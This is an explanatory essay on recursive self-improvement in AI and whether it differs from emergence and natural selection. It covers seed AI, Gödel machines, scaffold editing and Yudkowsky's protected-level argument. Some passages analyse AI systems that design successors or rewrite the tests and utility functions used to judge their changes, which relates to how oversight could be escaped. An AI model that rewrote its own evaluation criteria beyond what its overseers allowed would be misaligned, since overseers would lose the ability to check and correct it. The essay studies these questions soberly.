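# Recursive self-improvement in AI, and whether it is a distinct process from emergence and evolution

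## What do emergence, natural selection and recursive self-improvement mean?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system improves the abilities it uses to improve itself, or designs a more capable successor that does the same. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026), a survey of how AI agents improve themselves, gives a working definition in which the system takes part in modifying itself, keeps the modifications, and uses the revised version for both its ordinary tasks and the next improvement. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher and writer on AI who coined the term "seed AI" for an AI designed to do this, claimed in 2002 that full recursive self-improvement has no analogue among known processes, including natural selection and human culture.

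Deciding whether recursive self-improvement is distinct from emergence and natural selection requires fairly exact definitions, because more than one of these terms can apply to the same thing. Emergence describes how a whole relates to its parts, while natural selection is a mechanism by which populations change. Both apply to a cat, since selection shaped its ancestors and its behaviour arises from the interactions of its cells.

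### Emergence, weak and strong

Emergence occurs when a whole with many interacting parts shows patterns or behaviour that no part has alone. A snowflake, for example, has six arms, though no water molecule does. This definition may be too broad, since file cabinets and decks of cards also have properties that their parts lack, as David Chalmers points out in *Varieties of Emergence* (2002). Philosophers therefore add a condition about whether someone who knew everything about the parts could work out the whole.

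In *Weak Emergence* (1997), the philosopher Mark Bedau considers a system of small parts and a rule for how the parts change from one moment to the next. He calls a large-scale feature of the system weakly emergent if one can derive it from the rule and the starting conditions (plus any outside disturbances), but only by simulation, which means applying the rule repeatedly to see whether the feature appears.

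His example is the Game of Life, devised by the mathematician John Conway. It runs on a grid of square cells, each alive or dead. The only rules are that at every step a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives only if two or three are. A pattern of five living cells called a "glider" travels diagonally across the grid at one cell every four steps, although the cells themselves never move. Another five-cell pattern, the R pentomino, scatters debris and gliders and keeps changing for 1,103 steps before it settles down. The only known way to find that number is to run the pattern.

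Bedau means this as a fact about the system, so even an arbitrarily fast computer would have to go through the steps. For the R pentomino, the only evidence is that nobody has found a shortcut. For Life in general, there is a proof. Life patterns can form a general-purpose computer, and no procedure can determine, for every program it might run, whether the program will ever stop. So no procedure can determine, for every starting pattern, whether it will ever settle. *A deductive argument for strong emergence based on the Halting Problem*, by Murialdo, Cespedes and Cifuentes, sums up weak emergence well as predictable but incompressible.

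Chalmers uses the same term more loosely, for high-level facts that are unexpected given the low-level principles. He counts a lone glider as weakly emergent, because nobody reading the rules would expect it. It fails Bedau's test because its future is easy to predict. After four steps the glider has the same shape again, one cell further on, so finding its position a million steps later takes a single division. In most cases, though, the only way to learn whether a random scatter of cells will soon produce a glider is to run the simulation. From here on, "weak emergence" has Bedau's sense, which is better for comparing processes because it does not depend on the observer.

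Strong emergence is the claim that some facts about a whole do not follow, even in principle, from the facts about its parts. Chalmers thinks there is exactly one clear case, consciousness. He argues that a colour-blind scientist with complete physical knowledge of brains still could not deduce what it is like to see red. If he is right, there must be basic laws beyond those of physics that connect brain states with experience. Bedau finds strong emergence "uncomfortably like magic" and sees no science that uses it, but he is criticising a version in which the whole acts on its parts through powers that the parts do not supply. Chalmers does not rely on that version. He knows of no compelling example of it and thinks quantum mechanics is the most likely place to find one. Jessica Wilson's *Precis of Metaphysical Emergence* (2024) distinguishes weak emergence, which is compatible with physicalism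 (the view that everything is ultimately physical), from strong emergence, which is not. On Chalmers's account, nothing in chemistry, biology or economics is strongly emergent, including snowflakes and a cat's anatomy, apart from whatever depends on consciousness.

### Natural selection

Natural selection needs a population. The biologist Richard Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions:

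1. Individuals differ in their form, physiology or behaviour (variation).
2. Individuals with different traits survive and reproduce at different rates (differential reproduction).
3. Parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations (heredity).

The population will change while all three conditions hold. In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith (2007) calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary, though he also offers two reformulations.

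Lewontin points out that any entities with variation, reproduction and heredity may evolve, and that offspring could resemble their parents because of culture as well as chromosomes. The conditions do not mention genes, and they do not require a struggle over scarce food. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use are already under selection if one divides faster. He also describes selection among molecules. The biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues used an enzyme to copy strands of RNA in a test tube, and copying errors produced a mutant that resisted a chemical inhibitor. With the inhibitor present, the ordinary strand doubled every 4.1 minutes and the mutant every 2.0. At those rates, an hour of unchecked copying would raise the ratio of mutant to ordinary strands about 40,000-fold. Natural selection cannot act on snowflakes, which vary and differ in how long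 they last, because they leave no offspring that resemble them.

Most advantages are far smaller than the RNA mutant's. Suppose a million bacteria include 1,000 with a mutation that gives them a 1% advantage: for every 100 descendants that ordinary bacteria leave, the same number of mutants leave 101. If p is the mutants' share of the population, their share in the next generation is

p′ = 1.01p / (1 + 0.01p).

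In the first generation, the mutants' share rises only from 0.100% to 0.101%. But the ratio of mutants to ordinary bacteria grows by a factor of 1.01 each generation, like money at compound interest.

| Generation | Mutants' share of the population |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 232 | 1% |
| 473 | 10% |
| 694 | 50% |
| 915 | 90% |
| 1,156 | 99% |
| 1,388 | 99.9% |

For bacteria that divide once an hour, the mutants make up half the population in about a month. For a species with generations of 25 years, the same spread takes more than 17,000 years. Genes with larger advantages spread much faster. Lewontin cites a gene in evening primroses whose pollen outcompetes that of a competing gene by 2.7 to 1. If nothing opposed it, this advantage would cut the competing gene's frequency tenfold in 2.3 generations.

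The arithmetic leaves out luck. Even a useful mutation usually disappears by chance when only one individual carries it. With a 1% advantage in a large population, the standard approximation gives it about a 2% chance of lasting. The arithmetic also starts after the mutation has appeared. Selection changes how common a variant is, but something else, such as a copying error, has to produce it.

### Optimisation, improvers and content bases

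Natural selection and human thought look very different, but both can produce designs that would be very unlikely to arise by chance. In his 2008 essay *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, Yudkowsky describes an optimisation process as one that can hit small targets in a large search space, which may be a space of possible designs or of possible futures. He uses a car as an example. If its parts were jumbled at random, the result would almost certainly not be able to travel at all. Working cars are a minute fraction of the possible arrangements, yet car makers produce them every day.

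A small calculation shows how selection can do this without foresight. If a design has 20 on-off switches, each with one right setting, setting them all at random succeeds about once in a million tries. But if each correct setting brings some benefit by itself, and the process keeps each one as it turns up, each switch needs two random tries on average, or about 40 tries in total. Variation supplies the tries, heredity keeps the successes, and differential reproduction makes them common enough for the next success to build on. If there is no benefit until all 20 switches are right, selection has no partial successes to keep, and the chance of success is again about one in a million per try.

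Like natural selection, a person planning something generates possibilities and keeps the good ones, but a person can do much of this mentally, for example by rejecting a bridge design that would collapse before anyone builds it. Because planners can picture the finished thing, they can also reach designs that have no working intermediate versions. Both processes count as optimisation, though selection makes efficient replicators common, while people want many things. Yudkowsky calls this description an approximation, since neither evolution nor human beings pursue one consistent measure of value. Planning is also far faster. Yudkowsky says that complex new biological designs take millions of years, while a programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon.

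Freezing reliably arranges water molecules into snowflakes, though such arrangements are very rare among all the possible ones. But snowflakes have no task to do well or badly, and they are no better now than they were a thousand years ago. The definition of optimisation covers processes that find designs or outcomes which perform well by some standard. On that reading, a snowflake is emergent but not optimised.

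Yudkowsky next distinguishes the *improver*, the part of a process that does the improving, from the *content base*, which the improver works on and adds to. In biology, the improver is natural selection and the content base is the gene pool. Genes for a better eye accumulate there and open the way to further genes that make use of sight. In science, the improver is the human brain and the content base is knowledge. Calculus made it easier to discover laws of motion, which made further discoveries easier. A cat's brain also solves problems, but most of what a cat learns is lost when it dies, so no comparable content base builds up. Language and writing let human discoveries accumulate.

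Yudkowsky calls self-improvement weak when the content base builds on itself while the improver stays roughly constant, and strong when changes to the content base make the improver more capable. In AI, the improver and the content base can be the same program. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Self-Taught Optimizer, a short program that takes another program and a way of scoring it, prompts a language model for several improved versions, and returns the one with the highest score. Its designers then gave it its own code to improve. An experiment with a related system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, suggests why the distinction between weak and strong self-improvement matters. That system rewrites the code of its own coding agent and keeps an archive of the variants. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) reports that gains tapered off quickly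 when one fixed agent made all the modifications, but continued when the improved agents made them.

### Weights, training and scaffold

What exactly changes when an AI system "improves itself" depends on how such systems are built. A large language model, the kind of AI that writes text and code, is a neural network: a long series of simple arithmetic operations whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers, the weights. Programmers do not choose these numbers. They write a training program, which shows the network a piece of text, has it assign probabilities to the next word or word fragment, and measures the error. For every weight, the program then calculates how the error would respond to a small change in that weight, and moves it a little in the direction that lowers the error:

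new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the error.

If a weight is 0.50, the slope is 2 and the step size is 0.01, the new weight is 0.48. The program repeats this update over enormous amounts of text. Further training on tasks makes successful answers more likely. Developers then usually freeze the weights and release the model.

A model by itself only turns input into output. To make it an agent, developers add a scaffold, the ordinary program code around the model that gives it tools, memory and a working procedure. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) also calls this a "harness" and includes in it the standing instructions, the code that decides what happens next and the rules for when to stop. The model's weights are numbers that people find very hard to interpret, but people can read and edit the scaffold. The agent can too, which is why Chen and colleagues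 call scaffold editing the most concrete form of an agent rewriting itself.

*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) treats a self-improving system as a pair (W, C), where W is the frozen weights and C is the code that can change. Rewriting C takes few resources and can keep helping as long as each rewrite lets the system reach new solutions. The paper argues that the frozen weights plausibly limit performance, which levels off at or below the best that W allows once rewrites stop expanding what the system can reach. Raising that limit requires changing the weights or the network's architecture. *SIA* (2026) describes a system that both edits its scaffold and updates the model's weights through further training.

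Building a successor goes further, because developers training a new model can change everything that went into the old one, including the architecture, training data, training program and amount of computing power. If the old model wrote some of the training program or chose some of the data, it has helped produce a model more capable than itself without any change to its own weights. The improver is then the whole research operation, including people, older models and computers.

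Each of these routes needs some way to tell whether a change helped. Chen and colleagues define self-improvement relative to an evaluator, such as a set of software tests, a proof checker or a human judge. They call recursive self-improvement "open-ended" only when a system also modifies the criteria or machinery of improvement, with no fixed outside standard. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers in their survey study more limited systems that use an automatic signal to improve while people audit the results.

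## What is a seed AI, and what was it meant to do?

The argument behind seed AI is older than the term. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, the British mathematician I. J. Good (1959) expected that once a machine was good enough, people could have it design an even better one, and that an "explosion" would follow.

The argument took its best-known form in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, often dated 1965). Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century. He called it the last invention that people need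 ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control, a condition that later quotations often omit.

The first step of Good's argument is sound if people designed the machine, since a better designer should be able to improve on their work. The same reasoning applies to each later machine. But the gains could shrink towards nothing, in which case there would be no explosion even though each machine was better than the last. Good also starts with a machine that already outdoes everyone, so his argument doesn't cover how to build the first one.

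### Programs that edit themselves

A more modest plan is to write a program that can change its own methods, then see how much it improves. The American computer scientist Douglas Lenat did this with Eurisko, which he described in 1983. Eurisko used heuristics, or rules of thumb about what is worth trying, and could revise them and add new ones.

Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, called the results of Eurisko and an earlier Lenat program significant and unprecedented, though controversial and perhaps mildly exaggerated. He was surprised that almost nobody reused the design, apparently not even Lenat in his next project, Cyc. He guessed that the source code was not open and the program was too complex to rebuild in an afternoon. Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes Lenat's self-modifying learner as human-assisted and non-autonomous.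 Eurisko is therefore some evidence that a program can usefully revise its own rules, but not that it can keep doing so without human help.

Roman Yampolskiy's *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015) surveys programs of this kind and explains why most of them stall. Some modify themselves without getting better at anything, such as a computer virus that rewrites its own code to escape detection. Others improve, for example by tuning their own settings, but the gains shrink once they have found the easy ones. His example is an optimising compiler, a program that rewrites other programs so that they run faster. If it were run on its own code, it might become 20% faster the first time and 3% faster the second, but after a few more rounds it would stop changing, because the faster compiler still uses the same methods.

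Yampolskiy uses "recursive self-improvement" only for a system that improves its own ability to improve and could replace its whole algorithm several times. Inventing a faster kind of memory would count, but just adding more memory would not. In 2015 he knew of no working software that met this standard.

### Why a seed AI was no shortcut

Yudkowsky's 2002 paper, first printed in 2007, defines a seed AI as one "designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". He calls recursive self-improvement a consequence of seed AI, "not a cheap way to achieve AI", and rejects the idea of writing a simple program and waiting for it to become intelligent by rewriting itself. Most of the paper is about the general intelligence that has to come first.

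His reason is that an AI is a complicated system. Anyone redesigning it, whether a programmer or the AI itself, must understand how small pieces of code serve the purposes of the whole. So an AI that is bad at understanding complicated systems in general will be bad at understanding itself. Early on, an AI could improve only small parts of itself, using simple measures of success that its programmers supply, such as how quickly it retrieves a stored concept.

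He allowed one exception in principle. Natural selection produced general intelligence without having any, so a process that starts with an unintelligent core could perhaps do the same. But he could not think of a way to bring such a system within human morality, and he thought general intelligence was the better strategy.

An AI could help with programming before it matched people at everything. Compilers already produce most machine code because they are fast and never get bored. Yudkowsky also suggests giving an AI a sense for code, comparable to human vision. He compares human programmers to blind painters who work one pixel at a time. He thinks an AI with such a sense might program better than people while still lagging behind them at other tasks.

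Later developments partly fit this picture. The AI systems that now edit AI code are mostly language models, which had fairly general abilities before anyone asked them to edit it. But Yudkowsky expected designers to plan a mind as a set of specialised, interacting parts, whereas the developers of language models got most of that generality by training large networks on text.

### Self-encapsulation and the stages of development

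*Self-encapsulation* is Yudkowsky's term for the gradual process by which an AI becomes the cause of its own parts. Suppose programmers build an AI with a memory and a planning system, and the AI then rewrites the code that searches its memory. That code now has two sources, the programmers and the AI. If the programmers later improve the planning system and this makes the AI a better programmer, the AI may improve the memory search again, in which case one change by the programmers would have produced two improvements.

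The second improvement need not lead to a third. If the AI has rewritten only a few small components, these secondary effects will be small compared with the programmers' work. They grow as the AI writes more of its own parts, especially the parts it uses to think.

To describe how far this has gone, Yudkowsky sets out several scales. One of them runs from programmer-driven to AI-driven improvement:

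1. The AI makes at most the sort of changes that an optimising compiler makes. A programmer working with it is not noticeably more effective than one with an ordinary compiler.
2. The AI understands and improves a handful of components. This does not noticeably speed up the project, though a major change by the programmers very occasionally triggers further improvements.
3. The AI does a significant part of the work, but the programmers' creativity drives almost all of the overall progress.
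4. The AI and the programmers make roughly the same kinds of improvement. The programmers still contribute more, because they are better at it or have more working time.

Yudkowsky says the list stops there because the AI field treated the next part as taboo. He then adds the obvious next steps, in which the AI contributes as much as the programmers and later more than they do.

A separate scale describes whether the AI can keep improving itself. At the first stage, it applies a fixed set of routines until it has used them up, like the compiler. At the second, it can search for more improvements, but each one takes several times as much computing as the last. At the third, it can see many possible improvements at any moment, but only the programmers can make it smart enough to see new kinds. At the fourth, its own improvements sometimes also make it smart enough to see new kinds. At the last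 stage, which Yudkowsky calls open-ended self-improvement, progress continues without any programmers.

An AI can score high on one scale and low on the other. It might write 90% of a project's code and still stall if the programmers left, because it would run out of improvements it could find.

Yudkowsky compares open-ended improvement to a row of dominoes, and a small model shows why the threshold matters. Suppose that each improvement triggers, on average, r further improvements of the same size. One improvement by the programmers then leads to

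1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 / (1 − r)

improvements in all, as long as r is below 1. If r is 0.5, the total is 2. If r is 0.9, it is 10. At 1 or above, the sum has no limit. Yudkowsky said in 2002 that nobody knew where the point of open-ended improvement lay, or how fast progress would be after it.

He has two more scales. One measures the AI's understanding of its own code, from making changes that leave the algorithm unchanged to inventing new mental processes. The other measures overall intelligence, from single-purpose tools to minds that resemble human ones but are weaker.

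### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, named after the logician Kurt Gödel, may rewrite any part of its software, but only after it has proved mathematically that the rewrite is an improvement.

The machine starts with a program, p, which has one part that deals with the outside world, and may be mediocre at it, and another that searches for proofs. The program also contains axioms that describe the machine's hardware, p itself, what is known about the environment, and a utility function, u. Typically, u is the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's lifetime, after allowing for the resources used in computing.

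The proof searcher runs many small programs, each of which may propose a replacement for p and try to build a proof in its favour. These programs can extend a proof only by adding an axiom, applying a rule of logic or recording a fact about the machine's current state, so no invalid step can get in. The search succeeds when a proof ends in what Schmidhuber calls the target theorem:

u(switch to the new program now) > u(keep p and go on searching).

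The machine then runs the new program, which may overwrite everything in p, including the proof searcher.

Schmidhuber gives the example of a machine with a 100-year life that considers spending 10 years building faster hardware. Suppose it earns one unit of reward a year at its present speed, none while building, and afterwards an amount proportional to its speed. If the new hardware is 20% faster, the machine earns 90 × 1.2 = 108 units by building it, compared with 100 by keeping its present hardware.

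But the right-hand side of the target theorem also includes anything the searcher would find later. Suppose five more years of searching would produce a plan that doubles the speed, and the machine can rebuild only once. Waiting would yield 5 + 85 × 2 = 175 units. The target theorem is then false for the 20% plan, so the machine keeps searching. This is why Schmidhuber calls its rewrites globally optimal, not just better than doing nothing. The guarantee holds relative to the axioms, the utility function and the original search method.

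The proof does not always require such sums. If a change would double a subroutine's speed and take almost no resources to make, the machine only has to show that switching is better, not by how much. It can even replace its utility function, but only if the new one is provably better according to the old one.

Nobody has built a full Gödel machine. The main obstacle is search time. In Schmidhuber's design, a small program of l instructions, written in a language with K instructions, gets 1/Kˡ of the search time. If K is 64 and the program that would find the right proof has 20 instructions, its share is about one part in 10³⁶. A computer running a billion steps a second could take more than 10¹⁹ years to run one step of that program. Schmidhuber proves that the searcher has the best possible *order* of complexity, but that kind of result ignores constant factors, however large. He suggests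 adding useful theorems as axioms so that the machine need not prove them from scratch, but leaves open which ones to add.

Requiring proof also means that the machine must ignore some changes that would help, because by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Schmidhuber replies that humans cannot do much either when a rewrite's usefulness has no proof. This is hard to accept, because programmers regularly adopt changes that did well in tests and that nobody has proved to be improvements.

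Yampolskiy raises another obstacle, Löb's theorem, which implies that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove that everything it proves is true. The machine can still prove that a particular subroutine is faster. Approving a new proof searcher on the grounds that it will act only on proofs is harder, because that requires trusting the whole proof system. Schmidhuber thinks his design avoids trouble with later rewrites, since a proof of the target theorem already covers every change the new program would later make. He is right about any such proof the machine finds, but finding one remains just as difficult.

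In Yampolskiy's survey, the alternative to proof is a system with enough scientific skill to build and test its own replacement. Recent programs that rewrite their own code, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, rely on tests. Testing is far easier than proving, but it covers only the cases someone thought to try. Yampolskiy points out that a new version may play better chess but worse poker, and that small errors can build up unnoticed over many generations.

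### Arguments that it cannot work

In 2015 Yampolskiy considered even the possibility of recursively self-improving software unproven, and he collected arguments against it. One is meant as a proof by contradiction, in which a program that cannot solve some problem rewrites itself and then solves it. Since the rewriting was part of the solution, the argument goes, the original program could solve the problem after all. This doesn't rule out self-improvement, because it counts whatever a program might do after changing itself as something the program can already do. By that definition nothing can ever improve, and no student ever learns anything.

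Matt Mahoney makes another argument, based on a program's algorithmic complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that would produce it. Suppose each version of an AI writes the next with no outside input. Reproducing version n then requires only the first version and the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits to write down. After a million generations, the AI's complexity has grown by about 20 bits. Yampolskiy concludes that such a system could gain very little knowledge in practice.

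Mahoney's result shows that an isolated program cannot work out facts about the world that its code and starting data do not determine. It limits skill much less. The rules of chess fit on a page, and a short program could in principle compute perfect play from them, so perfect play has low algorithmic complexity even though no one has achieved it. An AI could therefore improve enormously at chess, mathematics or programming without adding much complexity in Mahoney's sense. The bound would also not apply to an AI that ran experiments and collected data.

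### From source code to successors

The meaning of "recursive self-improvement" has changed since 2002. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Tom Cunningham, 2026) collects definitions of it and related terms from 28 publications, beginning with Good's. In 2007 the AI researcher Steve Omohundro still described a single system that understands its own behaviour and changes itself. In Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), an early AI designs an improved version of itself. By 2025, many of the definitions concern AI companies. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, for example, define a type of AI that could substitute for any remote research worker at a leading developer, and ask whether it would set off a runaway loop in which AI develops better AI.

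None of this requires a program to edit its own source code. The change suits language models, whose abilities lie mostly in their weights.

In June 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, distinguished two versions of recursive self-improvement. In the "maximalist" version, an AI system is smart enough to design its own successor autonomously. In the "prosaic" version, AI laboratories become more productive and the gains compound. The same month, he and Marina Favaro used "recursive self-improvement" to mean only the maximalist version, and wrote that it had not happened yet and was not inevitable.

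So two people can agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun. Yampolskiy would probably have excluded much of the prosaic version. In 2015 he wrote that human scientists who build better AI with ever better tools are not really an example of self-improvement, because the scientists themselves stay the same. If the "self" is the whole laboratory, including its AI systems, the prosaic version can qualify, but its gains must compound. If an AI tool doubles researchers' speed once, progress becomes twice as fast but doesn't keep accelerating. For the speed-up to compound, the laboratory must use its extra progress to build tools that make it faster again.

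Ajeya Cotra's three milestones, also in Cunningham's collection, can be used to measure the shift from human to AI effort that Yudkowsky described. Each milestone is defined by what would happen to a field of work if either the people or the AIs were removed. At "adequacy", the AIs could just barely keep the work going without people. At "parity", removing the AIs would slow progress more than removing all the people. At "supremacy", removing the people would speed up progress. Clark's maximalist version requires at least adequacy in AI research, while the prosaic version could begin well before it.

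The definitions also differ in what is improved. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett describe a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems doing research improve their own algorithms on a fixed stock of computing power. Other definitions include hardware or the wider economy. The table separates what is improved from who improves it. People and AI can share the work in any row, but the process is recursive only when the result helps an AI system or its successor make the next improvement.

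| What is improved | When people improve it | When AI improves it |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | Programmers rewrite an agent's tools, memory or instructions | The agent rewrites them itself |
| Weights | Developers choose the data and tasks for further training | The system chooses them and starts its own training |
| Training method | Researchers invent and test a better way to train models | AI systems invent and test it |
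| Successor | A laboratory designs and trains the next model | A model designs and trains the next one (Clark's maximalist version) |
| Chips | Engineers design faster chips | AI systems design the chips that later models run on |

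## Why would intelligence improving itself be a new kind of process?

Yudkowsky claims that fully recursive self-improvement has "no analogue in any known process". He distinguishes weak from strong self-improvement to explain why evolution and human culture are not counterexamples, even though both build on their own results and both have sped up.

Development in the human line accelerated after it split from the other apes. Yudkowsky explains this by arguing that each adaptation for intelligence or language made further adaptations possible and tended to strengthen the selection pressure for more of them, though selection itself did not become smarter. He explains the growth of culture in the same way. A change in the human brain started that growth, but culture has grown too quickly to change the brain much.

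A seed AI, by contrast, would improve the same intelligence it uses to make improvements. Yudkowsky expected that even a modest AI could add to its own expertise. He thought improving its mental skills would take more intelligence, and improving the low-level code beneath them would take more still.

In a mailing-list exchange the same year, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel described three grades of self-modification. In the lowest, a system changes its high-level ways of learning while its low-level learning mechanisms stay fixed, as when a person picks up better study habits. In the middle grade, it can adjust those mechanisms, for example by adding new neurotransmitters to a brain. In the highest, it can replace the neurons. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: Seed AI milestones*, classed the lowest grade as weak self-improvement and the other two as strong.

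By that standard, learning how to learn is not enough. An AI agent that rewrites its scaffold while its weights stay fixed may be more like a student who improves their study habits than a brain that grows new neurons. The case isn't clear-cut, though, because the scaffold also controls how the agent searches for answers.

### The protected-level argument

Yudkowsky gave the idea a more general form in *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*. He separates what an optimisation process produces, such as cats, from the structure that does the optimising, such as the cycle of mutation, reproduction and selection. He calls that structure a protected level if it runs in the background and its products do not rewrite it. He compares a process with a protected level to someone jumping from island to island, where good islands tend to lie near better ones. The jumper can make faster and faster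 progress, but the jumper's legs, which represent the optimising structure, stay the same.

His argument runs as follows:

1. Genes seldom alter how natural selection works.
2. Human knowledge seldom alters the brain that produces it.
3. A sufficiently capable AI could alter whatever does its thinking.
4. So in such an AI, no level that does the optimising would stay fixed.

Yudkowsky concludes that intelligence improving itself would break with all of history since the first replicator. This conclusion assumes that natural selection and human minds are the only important optimisers so far. He defends the assumption by pointing out that other animals have narrow abilities. Beavers build dams and bees build hives, but a beaver cannot work out how to build a hive.

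Premise 1 is a claim about frequency, so testing it would require counting the evolved traits that have changed how organisms vary or inherit, and measuring how much each one mattered. Yudkowsky's evidence is that the exceptions he lists (cells, DNA and sexual recombination) are so powerful and so rare that biologists divide the history of life by them. This shows that the famous exceptions were important, but there could still be many small ones, such as slight changes in mutation rates, that biologists wouldn't use to mark an era. How often such changes have improved evolvability is a question for biology.

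On premise 2, Yudkowsky points out that people have the same main brain structures as the first farmers, even though knowledge has grown since then. He thinks writing and science have been powerful enough to shape history but have had only shallow effects on the brain. He also thinks people give them too much of the credit, since chimpanzees would not get far if they were told to test their ideas by experiment.

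The chimpanzee example shows that science needs a human brain. But a child who grew up without language or teaching wouldn't get far either, so the example doesn't show that the brain is the whole improver. If the improver is a trained person with instruments, books and colleagues, then knowledge has already changed it a great deal. Culture may also have changed the brain itself, but that claim needs separate evidence.

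Premise 3 was a prediction, and the best evidence for it would be an AI that understands and improves how it thinks. Yudkowsky had no such example in 2002, so he argued from a hypothetical case. If people built an AI and improved it until its general intelligence roughly equaled their own, they would have shown that people can solve the problem of improving its code. He thought it would be "biological chauvinism" to insist that an equally intelligent AI never could.

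That is a good reason to think the task possible, but an AI as capable as one person would still be less capable than the thousands of people who may have built it. It might make up the difference by running many copies of itself. It would also need to understand what it was changing. This is a serious difficulty with trained networks, because an AI could be allowed to overwrite all its weights and still not know which to change.

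Step 4 follows only if the AI can change everything that does the optimising, including whatever decides which changes to keep. If an AI writes 100 new versions of its planning system and a fixed test picks the best one, the test does part of the optimising, because a different test would pick a different version. Most of the self-improving systems that Chen and colleagues surveyed rely on an outside signal of this kind, so they still have a protected level.

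An AI that could also change the test would need a way to tell whether the new test was better. It could judge each new test by the previous one, as a Gödel machine does when evaluating a replacement for its utility function. No test would then be permanent, but one would always be in force. This is enough for Yudkowsky's conclusion, but it is a demanding requirement, since a system can rewrite nearly all of its code and still not meet it.

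### Do hardware and physical law count?

An AI could not alter the laws of physics or, at first, the machine code its chips run. Yudkowsky accepts that these would be protected levels "of a sort", but argues that they would not do the optimising.

One way to check this is to imagine replacing the fixed part. The same AI program running on a different make of chip should produce much the same designs, though perhaps more slowly, because the chip only carries out the steps. Replacing a scientist's brain with a chimpanzee's would give very different results, even with the same laboratory and instructions, because the brain determines which ideas come up and which survive. Physical law also underlies evolution and human thought, so it cannot be what separates them from self-improving AI.

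But hardware can limit a search without directing it. In his 2008 essay *What I Think If Not Why*, Yudkowsky expected that an AI past a certain point would improve rapidly until it neared the limits of its current hardware. It would then need more or better chips to go much further.

He thought an AI could get these far more easily than a species can get a bigger brain. By his 2002 figures, the prefrontal capacity of the human line grew about sixfold relative to other primates in the five million years since *Australopithecus*. Computing power that doubles every 18 months grows sixfold in 3.9 years, and a promising project could buy more machines. But human engineers and factories produced that growth in computing, so an AI that had to wait for them would still depend on an outside improver it could not redesign.

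### Do the exceptions make it a difference of degree?

Sex, DNA and science all changed the process that produced them, but Yudkowsky claims that such changes were rare and simple before AI. He describes DNA as just separating stored information from moving machinery, and sex as just recombining groups of genes at random. He thinks a good programmer would come up with both ideas within ten minutes of considering the design.

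This makes the difference partly one of degree, in how much of the improver changes and how often. A difference of degree can still matter greatly if there is a threshold. In the domino model, a chain of improvements dies out if each one triggers 0.9 more on average, but can keep growing if each triggers 1.1. Calling the process recursive does not establish whether AI would cross such a threshold.

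Premise 1 is also ambiguous, because "natural selection" can mean two things. It can mean the general principle that populations change when Lewontin's three conditions hold. Genes cannot alter that principle, but an AI could not alter the equivalent principle for its own searches either, which is that keeping the better candidates tends to improve the results. The term can also mean the machinery by which particular organisms vary and inherit traits, such as the enzymes that copy and repair DNA. Genes encode those enzymes, so mutations can change them.

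A fair comparison has to use the same meaning on both sides. If premise 1 is about the principle, it is true but does not distinguish AI. If it is about the machinery, it is a substantial claim that could be false.

It would be harder to find an earlier process in which the system doing the improving was redesigned both completely and on purpose. Nobody planned sex or DNA, and although people did plan many improvements in scientific method, these left most of the brain as it was. The AI that Yudkowsky describes would use knowledge of how its own improving system works to redesign all of it.

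| Process | What does the improving | Changes that came from its own products | What has stayed fixed, or would |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Mutation, inheritance and differential reproduction | Cells, DNA and sex, all unplanned | Selection still favours only what helps at the time |
| Human culture | Human brains, with their tools and institutions | Writing and scientific method, partly planned | The brain's main structures |
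| Fully self-modifying AI (hypothetical) | The AI's own program | Any part of the program, by design | Machine code at first, and physical law |

### The argument from foresight

Yudkowsky separately argues that selection and human designers find new designs in different ways. Selection can build only on partial successes, as in the example of the 20 switches, whereas a human designer can change several parts at once, or add a part that is useless now but will be needed later.

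His example is a simplified eye. Suppose the retina, lens, cornea, iris and optic nerve each depend on a separate gene that 20% of the population carries. The chance that an individual has all five is 0.2⁵, or 1 in 3,125. A gene for a better lens would bring little benefit, because few of its carriers would have the other parts it needs. Selection avoids this problem by establishing one part at a time. Once nearly everyone has a retina, a gene for a lens is useful to nearly everyone who carries it.

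That works as long as each stage is an improvement on the one before. Suppose instead that four proteins in a bacterium communicate through a chemical signal. A different chemical would work better, but only if all four proteins change together. If only some of them change, the signal fails and the cell dies.

Say that each of the four mutations arises once in a million cell divisions. The chance that all four arise in the same division is then

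(1/1,000,000)⁴ = 1 in 10²⁴.

A population of a billion bacteria, each dividing once an hour, would produce such a cell about once every 10¹⁵ hours, which is about eight times the age of the universe. The mutations cannot build up one by one either, because every cell with an incomplete set dies. A genetic engineer who understood the four proteins could write all four new genes and insert them together, so no cell would have to survive with an incomplete set.

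Selection might still reach the new design indirectly. If the bacterium happened to acquire spare copies of the four genes, the copies could change one at a time while the originals kept the old signal working. So the example shows only that selection cannot reach the design directly. The engineer can, but needs to know enough about the proteins to predict that the new design will work.

The foresight argument draws the line between processes in a different place from the protected-level argument. It separates design from selection, but by itself it doesn't separate self-improving AI from ordinary engineering, because human engineers already have foresight.

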